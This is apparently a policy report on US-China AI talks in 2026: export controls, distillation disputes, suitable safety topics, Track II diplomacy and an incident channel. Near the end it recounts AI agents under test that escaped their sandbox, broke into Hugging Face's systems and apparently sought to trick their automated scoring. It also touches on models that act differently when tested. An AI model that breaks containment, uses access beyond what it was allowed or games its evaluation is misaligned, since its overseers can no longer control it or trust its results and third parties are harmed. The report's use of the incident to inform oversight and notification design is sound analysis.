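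On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards. Three days later the government ordered the company to restrict foreign access to both models, and Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from public use. By mid-July officials had lifted the controls on Fable 5 but still reserved Mythos 5 for approved American users.

The order is weak evidence of American intentions towards China in particular, because it also shut out allies. But it put Chinese officials in an odd position, because Washington wanted to discuss AI-enabled hacking with them while denying China one of the best tools for defending against it.

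The release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July started a more direct quarrel. Its quality led some people in Washington to argue that Chinese firms had copied American models through distillation, and Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. China's Commerce Ministry called such proposals a double standard and "AI hegemonism", as Xiao recounts. On 8 September, 12 days before officials met in New York, American agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting abilities from American models. Anthropic separately blamed seven Chinese laboratories for campaigns against Claude. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that none of these disclosures measures how much Chinese AI owes to distillation. Some companies may well have copied American models, but that doesn't establish that copying explains Kimi K3's quality.

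China's warning about a backdoor in Claude came the same summer. Xiao worries that such reciprocal moves could become a cycle that undermines the dialogue. An accusation of distillation or a notice about a backdoor could be a sincere security warning, an attempt to hurt a commercial rival, or both. Engineers from the two countries could examine some of the evidence together, but neither government is known to have proposed this.

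More restrictions followed the September summit. On 19 October the State Department sanctioned five Chinese companies and investment entities linked to Linwei Ding, whom an American jury had convicted of stealing AI secrets from Google, according to IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026). Washington also told federal civilian agencies to stop using AI from Chinese companies. China's Commerce Ministry condemned both steps the next day. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reports that the ministry's statement also expressed hope that the United States would "make good use" of the AI dialogue. Beijing used the talks as a standard for criticising American conduct, which is a mild form of linkage, but did not threaten to leave them.

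### The chip rule before Shenzhen

Bessent's 10 November speech in favour of the dialogue drew similar criticism. Two days later an editorial in China Daily, a state newspaper, supported AI talks but said the United States was contradicting its calls for cooperation by restricting technology exports.

On 16 November, as Trump left for Asia, the Commerce Department issued a 132-page rule on remote access to American chips. Until then, Chinese companies could legally rent time on Nvidia's most powerful chips in data centres in Thailand, Malaysia and other foreign countries (Stanciuc, 2026, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*). The rule requires overseas data centres that serve companies from China and certain other countries to identify their end users. It also requires exporters to get licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil.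 The department skipped the usual public comment period but gave companies with pending sales 90 days to get the licences (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

American officials described the rule as closing a loophole in existing restrictions. Its timing may have had more to do with political pressure in Washington than with Shenzhen. Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive four days earlier, after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to lead Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American authorities suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Bessent had publicly criticised the Commerce Department for acting too late against Megaspeed, so the department was under pressure to look tough.

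China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" that ran counter to the two sides' common understandings, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry promised countermeasures if Washington persisted but also asked for consultations, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

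Neither ministry identified the understanding that Washington had supposedly broken. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Greer said in September that the New York talks excluded export controls on AI chips, although Beijing wanted to reopen the subject. An American could therefore say that Washington had promised nothing about chips. Chinese officials may have thought that a general promise of stable relations ruled out a new restriction three days before a summit.

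### What does it show that the talks went ahead?

The rule did not visibly spoil the summit. On 18 November, Xi urged Asia-Pacific economies to coordinate more closely on AI (Stan, 2026, *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*). The next day he and Trump held hands and briefly hugged, though the disputes over chips remained open (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). When Bessent told CNBC about the understanding on military AI, he added that Washington had curtailed China's remote access to chips, and he did not treat the two as conflicting.

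An AI conversation can evidently survive a serious technology restriction. The presidents' discussion is only weak evidence of this, because they had other reasons to meet, including a tariff truce that was about to expire, and could discuss AI without arranging a separate meeting. The experts' session is a better test, but there is no record of whether it took place. On 24 November, the Chinese news outlet Caixin published an article by Gilad Abiri with a caption that still described the next dialogue as scheduled for that month. If the session was delayed, the chip rule could be the reason, but so could the difficulty of arranging a meeting in a busy month.

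The talks may also have survived because neither side expected much of the other. Chinese officials who already assumed that Washington would keep tightening its controls had no reason to cancel the talks when it did.

There is one hint that concern for the relationship has held back American restrictions. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reported Trump's suggestion that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed restrictions on chip exports to Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. Trump was guessing at a subordinate's motives during a quarrel between two departments, and he was referring to the relationship as a whole rather than to AI talks. If he was right, though, concern for relations with Beijing has delayed US restrictions, and critics of the talks can cite that delay.

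### Hostile intent or broken expectations?

A restriction can damage trust in two ways. It can confirm suspicions that the other government means harm, whenever it appears. It can also come as a surprise so close to a meeting that the negotiators look deceitful or unable to speak for their own government. The harm from a surprise should depend on its timing and on what people thought they had been promised, even when the restriction is small.

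A calculation shows why the surprise could do more damage. Suppose Beijing is 80% sure that Washington wants to hold back Chinese AI. Suppose also that a government with that aim would tighten chip controls in a given autumn 90% of the time, and one worried only about military uses would do so 60% of the time. A new rule then raises Beijing's estimate only to about 86%, because Beijing had largely expected the rule.

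Now suppose Beijing is 60% sure that American negotiators can hold their own government to a deal, and that a damaging restriction follows within days 10% of the time if they can and 50% of the time if they can't. One restriction then lowers Beijing's confidence from 60% to about 23%. These figures are invented, and the 80% in the first case may itself be the result of earlier restrictions, so a small change in belief does not mean that the whole series of controls did little harm.

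The actual cases differ in how much warning the other side had:

| Restriction | Nearest talks | Earlier signs of it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. guidance on Huawei chips, May 2025 | One day after Geneva | Few | Legal threats, and a truce close to collapse within weeks |
| U.S. ownership rule, September 2025 | Two weeks after Madrid | Press reports for months, but no date | Sweeping rare-earth controls |
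| Chinese rare-earth controls, October 2025 | Three weeks before Busan | Disputed | Threat of a 100% tariff |
| U.S. sanctions over Google secrets, October 2026 | Under four weeks after Washington | A conviction earlier that year | Protest, and a call to use the AI dialogue |
| U.S. rule on remote access, November 2026 | Three days before Shenzhen | A similar bill had passed the House | Conditional threat, and the summit went ahead |

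On balance, these cases suggest that China's reaction depends more on surprise than on practical harm. The Huawei guidance did China little harm, since Huawei sold few AI chips abroad and Washington could hardly police their use inside China. Yet it came a day after a truce and provoked a fierce reaction. The remote-access rule took away something Chinese companies were using, but it followed a long public debate and drew a milder response.

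Chinese commentary points the same way. The state-linked social media account Yuyuan Tantian, which had warned of containment before the September talks, was more hopeful after the summit. Its *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* (roughly, "What will the November AI dialogue discuss?") judged cooperation more likely than it had been some months earlier, even though the accusations of distillation had come in between. The account may only be following the official mood, but that mood had evidently not hardened with each American measure.

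Five cases cannot settle the question, however, and other things changed between 2025 and 2026. After the rare-earth dispute, both governments knew how much damage the other could do, so Beijing may have held back in November out of caution, and it may still retaliate later. The Huawei guidance also fits the other explanation, because a claim that Chinese companies are not allowed to use Chinese chips could easily look hostile whenever it was made. Most importantly, a growing belief in American hostility might show up in China's efforts to do without American chips rather than in diplomacy, and those efforts also have commercial causes.

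### Should the AI talks touch export controls?

MacCarthy and Schonander would keep export controls out of the AI talks, along with policy on open-weight models and Chinese access to American ones. They want each side to explain how it tests models and reduces risks, and to adopt whatever it finds useful, without negotiating. They point to the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, where neither government's restraint depended on the other's and the two negotiated only the timing and context of the announcement.

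This approach is attractive because it leaves neither side anything to withhold in a dispute over chips. If a Chinese laboratory adopts a better test because it wants safer models, it has no reason to abandon the test when Washington tightens a rule. MacCarthy and Schonander also argue that Washington should not use safety talks to limit Chinese capabilities, which addresses a real fear among Chinese officials. But even with an agreed agenda, Beijing will decide for itself whether to link the talks to other disputes. The Chinese delegation in Geneva turned to chips in 2024, and in October 2026 the Commerce Ministry mentioned the dialogue while protesting against sanctions.

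McGuire also wants export controls off the agenda, but he would tighten them while the talks continue. His best argument is that the United States need not make concessions to get talks that serve both countries. MacCarthy and Schonander quote his view that even escalating the controls would not "preclude co-operation with China on AI safety", and events in the autumn of 2026 have so far been consistent with that. The main weakness is that China can apply pressure too. In 2025 it answered the ownership rule with rare-earth controls, and Washington ended up suspending the rule. McGuire's approach also requires Chinese officials to believe American reassurances about accidents while his stated aim is to make them fear American AI.

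Xiao asks for much less, only that both governments hold off on new restrictions just before a dialogue. Neither would have to give up any control it considers necessary, and Chinese negotiators would not have to explain to their superiors why they were meeting people who had just embarrassed them. If the damage to trust comes mostly from surprise, this small concession would reduce it.

Her proposal would not have prevented the worst quarrels of 2025, because the Huawei guidance and the ownership rule came just after meetings. A pause both before and after each meeting would soon leave few days for new restrictions. Even a 30-day pause only before each meeting would have covered about 90 of the 115 days between 21 August and the Miami summit on 14 December 2026. Either government could then block restrictions by asking for more meetings. A one-week pause would be easier to keep. It would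 have changed the timing of the November chip rule, but not of the September accusations about distillation.

Advance notice could help where a pause is impractical, but officials can't give much of it because companies that learned of a coming chip rule would hurry to buy before it took effect. A call the evening before would at least keep negotiators from hearing the news from reporters.

The fourth possibility is to trade chips for safety commitments. Chinese officials sought this bargain in 2024, and Singer wants Washington to keep rejecting it. The case for it is stronger than its reputation in Washington suggests. It would give Beijing something it wants, and easing controls would be a credible signal that Washington is not determined to hold China back, since a government that was would be reluctant to ease them. At Busan, the two governments showed that they can trade one restriction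 for another.

But in Busan each side suspended a measure that it could reimpose, and each could see whether the other had complied. Exchanging chips for safety promises would be different, because Washington could not recall the chips after delivery, and a Chinese promise to test models more carefully would be hard to check and easy to abandon. Such a bargain would also give Beijing a reason to delay precautions it might otherwise take for its own benefit, so that it could trade them for concessions later.

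The terms of such a bargain may also be changing. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said after Shenzhen that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best that China can buy under licence, because they were trying to build their own. But he had an interest in making American controls look painless, and Beijing's anger over remote access suggests that it still wants chips better than the H200, which are the ones Washington is least willing to sell.

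## Which AI risks can the two sides discuss, and what can unofficial talks add?

If export controls stay out of the AI talks, officials still have to decide what to discuss. A Cold War case shows what makes a subject suitable. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic designs of locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) explains that this was possible because both countries wanted to avoid an accidental detonation, and the early locks were simple enough to describe without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

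A workable subject for AI talks is a risk that threatens both countries, that officials on both sides define in roughly the same way, and that they can discuss while disclosing little of military or commercial value. Few risks meet all three conditions, because knowing how to prevent a serious danger often helps somebody cause it.

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, looked for similar definitions in 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, including laws, standards and company papers. They found strong agreement about unreliable systems and about telling users how a system works, which can also be concerns with ordinary software. Agreement was only moderate on dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a weapon.

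The researchers collected these documents in April 2024, and much of the American material came from a Biden executive order that Trump has since rescinded. Chinese policy has changed too. Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, reported in September 2026 that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and AI-related biological risks. The researchers also warn that common ground does not show where talks would be most valuable.

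### How the main subjects compare

These ratings are rough judgements:

| Subject | Danger to both | Similar definitions | Cost of disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse by non-state groups | High | Partly | Low for general warnings |
| Biological risk | High | Increasingly | High for technical details |
| Attacks on infrastructure | High, but each government also hacks the other | Partly | High |
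| Model testing | High | Increasingly | Depends on the method |
| Open-weight models | Disputed | Partly | Low, since the models are public |
| Nuclear command | High | Yes, on the principle | Low for the principle, very high for the systems |
| Military AI | Moderate | Little | High |

In May, Bessent emphasised misuse by non-state groups and said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep powerful models away from them. Siddiqui and colleagues found that both countries want to prevent the theft of model weights, the trained parameters that make a model work. But Chinese companies let anyone download the weights of almost all their models, so non-state groups can get those without stealing them. American officials could therefore hardly discuss such groups for long without raising these open-weight models. The governments also disagree about which groups are dangerous. For example,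 Washington removed the East Turkestan Islamic Movement from one of its terrorism lists in 2020, while Beijing still regards it as a terrorist organisation.

MacCarthy and Schonander think the two sides could work on making open-weight models safer, since nobody has found a reliable way to stop users from removing a developer's safeguards. They oppose pressing China to restrict the models, partly because US policy since July 2025 has been to encourage them. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University also warns against using AI security as an "all-purpose justification" for treating open-source models as a security matter. A narrower subject for talks would be how a developer decides that a model is safe to release in full. Chinese companies have some experience with this. AI Safety in China reported a staged release of the GLM-5.3 model in September.

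The two countries have both worried about biological risk from AI, but they have tested models for different things. Siddiqui and colleagues report that a Chinese state-linked institute tested models' answers about hazardous chemicals as a type of illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. American testers asked how much more a model would help a weapon-maker than the internet already does. A model that refuses to provide a forbidden recipe could pass the Chinese kind of test but fail the American kind if it helped a user correct a failed experiment. Officials could explain this difference without revealing much, but sharing lists of the most dangerous experiments would reveal a great deal, so they would have to discuss the purpose of a test and leave out its questions.

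Attacks on infrastructure are probably the most urgent subject. Hass said in July that the two governments seemed most concerned about AI making cyberattacks worse, including attacks on critical infrastructure. Infrastructure attacks are also among the hardest subjects to discuss. Bucknall and colleagues point out that estimating how much damage an AI model could do to a country's networks may require detailed knowledge of those networks. Neither government would share that knowledge with a rival whose hackers are already trying to break into its networks.

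The two governments have already agreed on the main principle about nuclear command. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua suggests bringing in other nuclear powers and, separately, working out detailed rules for assessing and controlling the risks, according to Concordia AI's summary of his views in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. He considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. Bringing in Britain, France or Russia would not require either side to disclose anything. Detailed rules would be more useful, but officers would have to reveal something about how their command systems use AI.

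Non-nuclear military AI may be better suited to unofficial talks for now. A commentary in China-US Focus, a Hong Kong website, argues that the two countries are unlikely to negotiate a treaty soon and that neither could check whether the other kept its promises. It recommends that experts discuss practice unofficially by working through cases and simulations.

### What thirteen experts thought

Kimmel, the former diplomat who doubts that China will negotiate while it is behind, asked two groups to rate 12 possible topics for official talks. One group was seven former American officials who had taken part in government dialogues with China under Obama, Trump or Biden, and the other was six people from Track II or AI safety work. They rated each topic from 1 to 5 on feasibility (the chance that official talks could make real progress) and value (how much the topic mattered for reducing serious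 risks from advanced AI).

Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable, but the former officials rated only two topics above 50% for feasibility: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to repair flaws in open-source software, which companies in both countries use. The second topic is complicated because anyone who learns of a flaw can exploit it until users install the repair. Since 2021, Chinese rules have required companies to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days, and some Americans fear that state hackers see those reports.

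The Track II group was more optimistic about nearly every topic and considered them more urgent. When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, the leading topics were chemical, biological, nuclear and similar threats from current or near-future models, biosecurity controls on models, non-state groups, and renewed talks on nuclear risk.

The former officials' estimates of feasibility deserve more weight, because the question was about talks between governments and they have probably learned from seeing talks with China fail. People who work on AI safety may be better judges of value. But both groups may be biased. The former officials' experience comes mostly from years when fewer people in Beijing worried about AI, and people who choose to work on unofficial talks are likely to believe in them.

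The sample is too small to establish a ranking. If one of the seven officials had given a topic a 2 instead of a 4, the group's average would have fallen by almost 0.3, which could move a topic across the 50% line. The former officials were Kimmel's professional contacts, and the other group came from contacts and referrals. The survey had no matching group of former Chinese officials, although feasibility depends as much on Beijing's willingness as on Washington's. The survey is better evidence that experienced American negotiators are pessimistic than that any particular topic will work.

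### How a safety method can help a rival

Suppose engineers want to know whether a model could help somebody make a biological weapon. They learn little if it answers a few plain questions poorly, because a determined user might get much more out of it. They therefore try better instructions, extra tools or further training to find the most the model can do, a process called elicitation.

Elicitation can also improve a model. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which greatly improved performance on many tasks. Testers used the instruction to measure what models could do, and developers later built it into some of their products. A government that shared a new technique like this would be telling its rival how to measure a danger and perhaps also how to build a better model. The scoring system can also help developers improve a model. For example,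 a developer who wanted a model to be good at hacking could use a test of hacking ability to see whether each change had made it better.

Bucknall and colleagues distinguish four risks of cooperating on safety research. Cooperation might advance the most capable models everywhere, help the rival more than one's own side, expose secrets about other technology, or give a hostile partner a chance to do damage. For example, engineers given access to a model for a joint test could tamper with the testing system. *Topics for Track IIs*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, adds that participants may unintentionally disclose what their own side's systems can do. A very specific question about containing a model that writes its own hacking tools might suggest that the questioner's side has one.

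On these grounds, Bucknall and colleagues judge that rivals can cooperate more easily on common protocols and verification than on evaluations or shared infrastructure. Protocols, such as a standard for securing model weights, are easier because they can record what both sides already know. Verification means confirming a claim, for instance about how much computing power a company used to train a model. An inspector in a data centre might still learn about its security. The Open Skies Treaty handled a similar problem by letting countries fly over each other's territory only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution.

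The researchers based their ranking on their own reasoning and did not try to measure how much good each kind of cooperation would do. The ranking is awkward for the official agenda, because Bessent expects the two sides to discuss testing models before release, and *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, calls such testing the strongest point of agreement. But some parts of testing carry much less risk than elicitation. Engineers could compare ways of checking whether a model has already seen the test questions during training, since its score would be meaningless if it had.

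Sheehan suggested others at a Brookings event in October, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). One was how to test systems that may behave differently when they recognise a test. Another was how to ensure that a sandbox, the closed environment in which engineers run a model, actually contains it. A better sandbox makes a model safer to study without making it more capable.

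### Sheehan's parallel action

In Sheehan's "parallel" approach, each country acts out of self-interest, without a bargain, and the two compare what they have learned. Bucknall and colleagues call this kind of arrangement "coordination".

Talks can make both countries safer without a bargain. Suppose a new safety test would impose 4 units of expense and delay on a country, while preventing accidents that would do 3 units of harm to that country and 2 to its rival. The country would be 1 unit worse off with the test, so it does not adopt it. If the rival's engineers then explain a method that reduces the expense and delay to 2 units, the country gains 1 unit by adopting the test, whatever the rival does afterwards.

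Parallel action fails if no cheaper method exists. If both countries adopted the test at its original cost of 4, each would get 3 from its own precautions and 2 from the other's, for a net gain of 1. But a country that left the test to its rival would gain 2 at no cost. Each therefore has reason to wait for the other, and only an enforceable agreement would solve the problem. Slowing the development of the most capable models probably presents the same problem, since a country that slowed down alone would fear losing its lead. Better sandboxes and stronger protection against theft are more like the cheaper method.

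Parallel action is realistic for the two governments at present. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said at the October event that arms control was the wrong framework for now, because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data to negotiate it. He preferred standards, principles and guidelines. Sheehan hoped only for something between cooperation and "unbridled competition".

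It also reduces predictability. China could stop using a test it had adopted for its own reasons without breaking a promise, and American officials might not hear about it. MacCarthy and Schonander want regular meetings where each side updates the other, which would help if the updates were honest. Kyle Chan of Brookings proposes "selective sharing", beginning with limited or already public information about incidents of concern.

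### The unofficial dialogues

Concordia AI counts 12 Track II dialogues on AI safety between China and the West, according to Kimmel. The count doesn't measure results, and some of the dialogues may involve few Americans. Officials also attend "Track 1.5" meetings, but don't formally negotiate there. One in Beijing in August 2026 had AI on its agenda, alongside trade and political trust, according to Global Times' *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing focuses on political trust* (2026).

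The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue began in 2019, four years before Biden and Xi agreed to official talks. Colin Kahl, a former head of policy at the Pentagon, introduced its work at a Brookings event (2025). In *Getting Along in the Complex World of AI*, Sun and Liu (2024) gave the Chinese hosts' view that the dialogue lets the two sides discuss their differences candidly and look for areas of cooperation. Three months before the official meeting in Geneva, they suggested that the governments start with terminology.

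The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior scientists from China and Western countries, not only the United States. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, which collected joint statements on AI in 2024, quotes the scientists' 2023 call for leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. No leading developer is known to have adopted that figure. In a later statement from Beijing, the scientists proposed red lines against AI systems that copy themselves autonomously or deceive regulators. Such statements show that prominent scientists in both countries take these risks seriously, but signing them does not commit any government.

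Other unofficial talks cover business. In October 2025, American and Chinese former officials, academics and industry experts met in Beijing for the eighth round of a dialogue on the digital economy, where they discussed semiconductors and other subjects. They published the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025). Unofficial participants can therefore sometimes agree on a text about subjects that governments keep out of their AI talks.

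### Why deniability helps

Edelman, who takes part in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, says unofficial talks let people explore ideas while governments keep "total deniability". If an American official asked whether Beijing would let outside engineers test a model, the question could sound like an offer to open American models in return. A professor can ask the same question, and if the answer is hostile, neither government has proposed or refused anything.

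Unofficial participants also have more time. Edelman, who used to work in government, says officials cannot spend 100 hours in dialogue or write 50-page studies of every issue. He does not claim that Track II has better access than official talks, but he hopes it can contribute better ideas.

Messages passed through unofficial talks are harder to believe because a government can disown them. An American who hears a new idea from a Tsinghua scholar has to guess whether it comes from the foreign ministry or only from the scholar. Unofficial talks are therefore more useful for finding out which proposals might be acceptable than for assuring anyone that a government will keep to them.

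### Did unofficial talks produce the Lima statement?

Experts, including former officials who knew the negotiators, had discussed AI and nuclear weapons for years before Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. These conversations could plausibly have made the idea familiar in Beijing, but no public draft or testimony from a Chinese negotiator links the statement to a particular dialogue. In their Brookings conversation in July 2026, Hass and Edelman discussed what unofficial (Track II) talks can contribute. They did not claim credit for the Lima statement, though confidentiality might have prevented them from doing so.

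The United States, Britain and France publicly committed to human control over nuclear weapons in 2022, and an American official urged China and Russia to do the same in May 2024, so Washington did not need to get the idea from Track II talks. Concordia AI credits the official Geneva meeting with producing the later agreement, but that claim also depends mainly on the order of events. At most, the public evidence suggests that unofficial talks may have helped Chinese officials accept an idea that Washington already held.

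Better evidence that unofficial contacts can matter comes from outside AI. In 2020, after a warning from participants in unofficial talks, American officials made calls that calmed Beijing's fear of an attack. The Brookings–Tsinghua group's years of work on AI terminology have had no such visible result, since the two governments could not agree on one name for the technology in September 2026.

### What holds the unofficial talks back

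The most obvious limit on unofficial talks is access to officials. Former officials such as Kahl can explain a proposal to old colleagues but cannot make them adopt it, and their contacts matter less after a change of administration. Chinese participants often work for state universities or institutes, which may give them a better route to officials but less freedom to disagree with them. Chan argues that official talks matter partly because they show Beijing's approval. That "green light from the top" could make it easier for other Chinese institutions to take part.

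Travel can be difficult as well. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. These are the people most needed in discussions of model testing. American academics who work with Chinese colleagues may have to check whether those colleagues are on sanctions lists and whether the subject falls under export controls.

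Some participants may fear punishment for saying too much. In 2023, China widened its counter-espionage law to cover documents and data related to national security, but did not clearly define which ones qualify. A Chinese engineer could reasonably wonder whether the law covers an account of a failed safety test. An American could face questions from an employer or the government about helping a rival. It is hard to tell how often such fears keep people quiet, since those who stay away seldom explain why in public.

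Unofficial talks also need funding. Founders Pledge's *Theories of change for track II diplomacy* lists grants of $100,000 for the Brookings dialogue and €115,000 for a U.S.-China session on AI and biological risk. These are small sums for governments, but a dialogue that depends on them may end when a donor loses interest. Founders Pledge recommends such grants to donors, so its case for their effectiveness deserves some caution.

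Kimmel suggests an inexpensive way for governments to hear from these groups. After the May summit, Washington invited public comments on a planned U.S.-China Board of Trade. It could do the same before AI talks and ask companies and researchers which safety work most needs the Chinese government's involvement. Former officials and scientists could then pass on what they had learned without knowing anyone in the administration, although Chinese participants would still need their own way to do so.

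## What would an AI incident channel need in order to work?

An incident channel has to work between scheduled meetings. The two governments have still not said publicly which incidents the channel would cover, who would send and receive alerts, how fast a reply is due or what should happen next. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that they also lack a common understanding of how to respond.

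Bessent's idea that each government should warn the other about its own models is ambiguous too. Anyone can run a Chinese open-weight model, so a criminal in Ohio could use one to attack a bank in Shanghai. Beijing would have no warning to give, and Washington could say that the model was Chinese. It would make more sense for the warning to come from the country whose company, agency or resident was operating the system, regardless of who trained it.

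### From a contact point to a full dialogue

Godek and Elmgren offer the most detailed plan, an AI Risk and Incident Dialogue. Officials would develop shared definitions of AI risks and incidents, routinely exchange information about risks and domestic rules, set procedures for notifying each other of incidents, and consult after an incident to review it. Appointed representatives would lead a coordinating group, supported on both military and non-military matters by subgroups of technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and people from industry. The governments would introduce the dialogue in phases.

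The plan adapts the format of the 1998 maritime agreement and borrows the use of appointed representatives from the Strategic and Economic Dialogue, a yearly series of cabinet-level talks that ended in 2016. Its notification procedures go further than the maritime agreement's duty to consult. If officials had to agree on definitions before they could send a warning, they might get stuck, as delegates to the maritime talks often have over what to discuss.

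Xiao's emergency contact points would avoid that wait, because each government could name an office immediately. She wants communication to cover major safety incidents, unexpected behaviour by frontier models, AI-enabled cyber events, large failures affecting critical infrastructure, and warnings about vulnerabilities. The American proposal of 20 September was much narrower. Stanciuc reported that it covered incidents serious enough to be national security events. Without an agreed threshold, an American official at a contact point would have to decide alone whether a model's odd behaviour in a laboratory justified a message to Beijing, and would probably not send one.

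Each government may also find it hard to name an office to run the channel. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the September talks, examines the gap between expertise and authority that Xiao also describes. In Washington, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, knows the most about testing frontier models. But companies cooperate with it voluntarily, it cannot block a release, and the White House pushed out its new head after four days in April 2026. The National Security Agency has more influence, but it also carries out offensive cyber operations, which would make it an awkward office for Beijing to call. The Treasury leads the talks with a small staff and little experience with AI. China divides the work among its internet regulator, several ministries, the security services and the military, and no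 Chinese agency has clear power to assess the risks of frontier models.

The Asia Society paper argues that if leaders endorse talks without capable agencies to support them, they will get a channel but no lasting process. It expects workable arrangements to take at least one to two years. These obstacles matter more for the dialogue than for the incident channel, because an office can pass on a warning without being able to test a model or overrule a company, though it does need to know whom to call.

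RAND's 2026 proposal for contingency planning assumes that it is in America's interest to keep open the option of working with China later, according to Society Speaks' *Contingency Frameworks for Future U.S.-China Cooperation on AI Assurance and Security* (2026). On that reasoning, Washington could choose a duty office, collect emergency numbers from AI companies and draft a standard notice now, whether or not Beijing is ready. This would at least shorten delays inside the United States, where most of the delay arose in the best-documented AI incident so far.

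### The July 2026 incident, day by day

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and had not applied all the safeguards it uses in public products. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. According to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), about 700 agents took part.

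OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) give enough dates to work out what US and Chinese officials could have told each other if the victim had been, for example, a Chinese research institute. The incident doesn't show how diplomats would have behaved, because it did not involve the Chinese government or a Chinese victim.

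| Date in 2026 | What people knew | What a channel could have carried |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One OpenAI team had seen an agent reach the internet without permission | Nothing |
| 5 July | OpenAI's security staff were dealing with an outage that agents had caused, but did not understand its wider meaning | Nothing |
| 11–13 July | The attack was at its height, and OpenAI did not know about it | Nothing from Washington |
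| 16 July | Hugging Face announced an attack by AI agents of unknown origin | A question from Beijing |
| 17 July | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data | "We are checking" |
| 19–20 July | An alert led OpenAI to its own agents and then to the link with Hugging Face | A first notice |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility | An update |
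| 28 July | OpenAI said the agents had also entered four accounts on other services | A further update |
| 26 August | OpenAI and two outside research groups published their findings | Material for a joint review |

Detection took the longest. OpenAI made the connection a week after the worst period ended and about eight weeks after the first warning sign. Before 20 July, an American duty officer would have had nothing to report to Beijing, even over a perfect channel. Hugging Face had meanwhile reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing whether the attacker was using a commercial or an open-weight model.

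For this reason, the channel should carry questions as well as notices. On 16 July a Chinese official could have described the attack and asked whether any American company was running something that matched it. American officials could have asked the laboratories, and OpenAI might have searched its records a few days sooner. At first, the Americans could honestly have replied only that nobody knew yet. Beijing should expect such delays and read little into a few days of silence.

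OpenAI has since tightened its monitoring, and says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. After the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Rules like these could save days, whereas a faster line between Washington and Beijing might save hours. Such rules would do little about a stolen model, or an open-weight model that a careless user runs at home.

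Xiao says a Chinese open-weight model, GLM-5.2, helped to contain the incident. Hugging Face describes a narrower role, saying that its staff used the model to analyse records of the attack after safeguards on commercial models blocked them from submitting the attacker's commands. Even timely notice might have been of limited use to people who had no tool for studying the attack.

### What should a notice contain?

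If the victim had been a Chinese institute, a first notice on 20 July could have read roughly like this:

> An AI system belonging to an American company entered your institute's computers between 10 and 13 July. The company was testing the system and believes nobody directed it to do this. The company has begun stopping the tests. We have attached a list of the accounts the system used so that you can close them. We do not yet know everything it copied or whether it entered other Chinese networks. We will write again within 24 hours.

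A notice should separate what the sender has confirmed from what it only believes, because early explanations often change. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said the agents had been trying to obtain the solutions to their test. METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups, later concluded that the agents already knew how to produce the answers and had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked, so that they could trick it. A government that had passed on the first explanation as fact would have had to correct it five weeks later, and a suspicious reader might have taken the correction for a change of story.

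A warning sent through the channel should also leave some details out, because safety information can help a rival improve its models. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) gives the example of research into how models work internally, which has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs. The victim needs to know how to recognise the intruding model and shut it out, but not how the developer made it so capable.

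This is difficult if the intruder has used an unrepaired software flaw. Describing the flaw to Beijing could endanger every American system that shares it, and some Americans already suspect that Chinese state hackers see the flaws companies report to the Chinese government. Washington could first send a list of accounts and addresses to block, then describe the flaw once the software's maker had issued a repair. Until then, the Chinese network might remain open to other attackers.

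### Checking whether a notice is true

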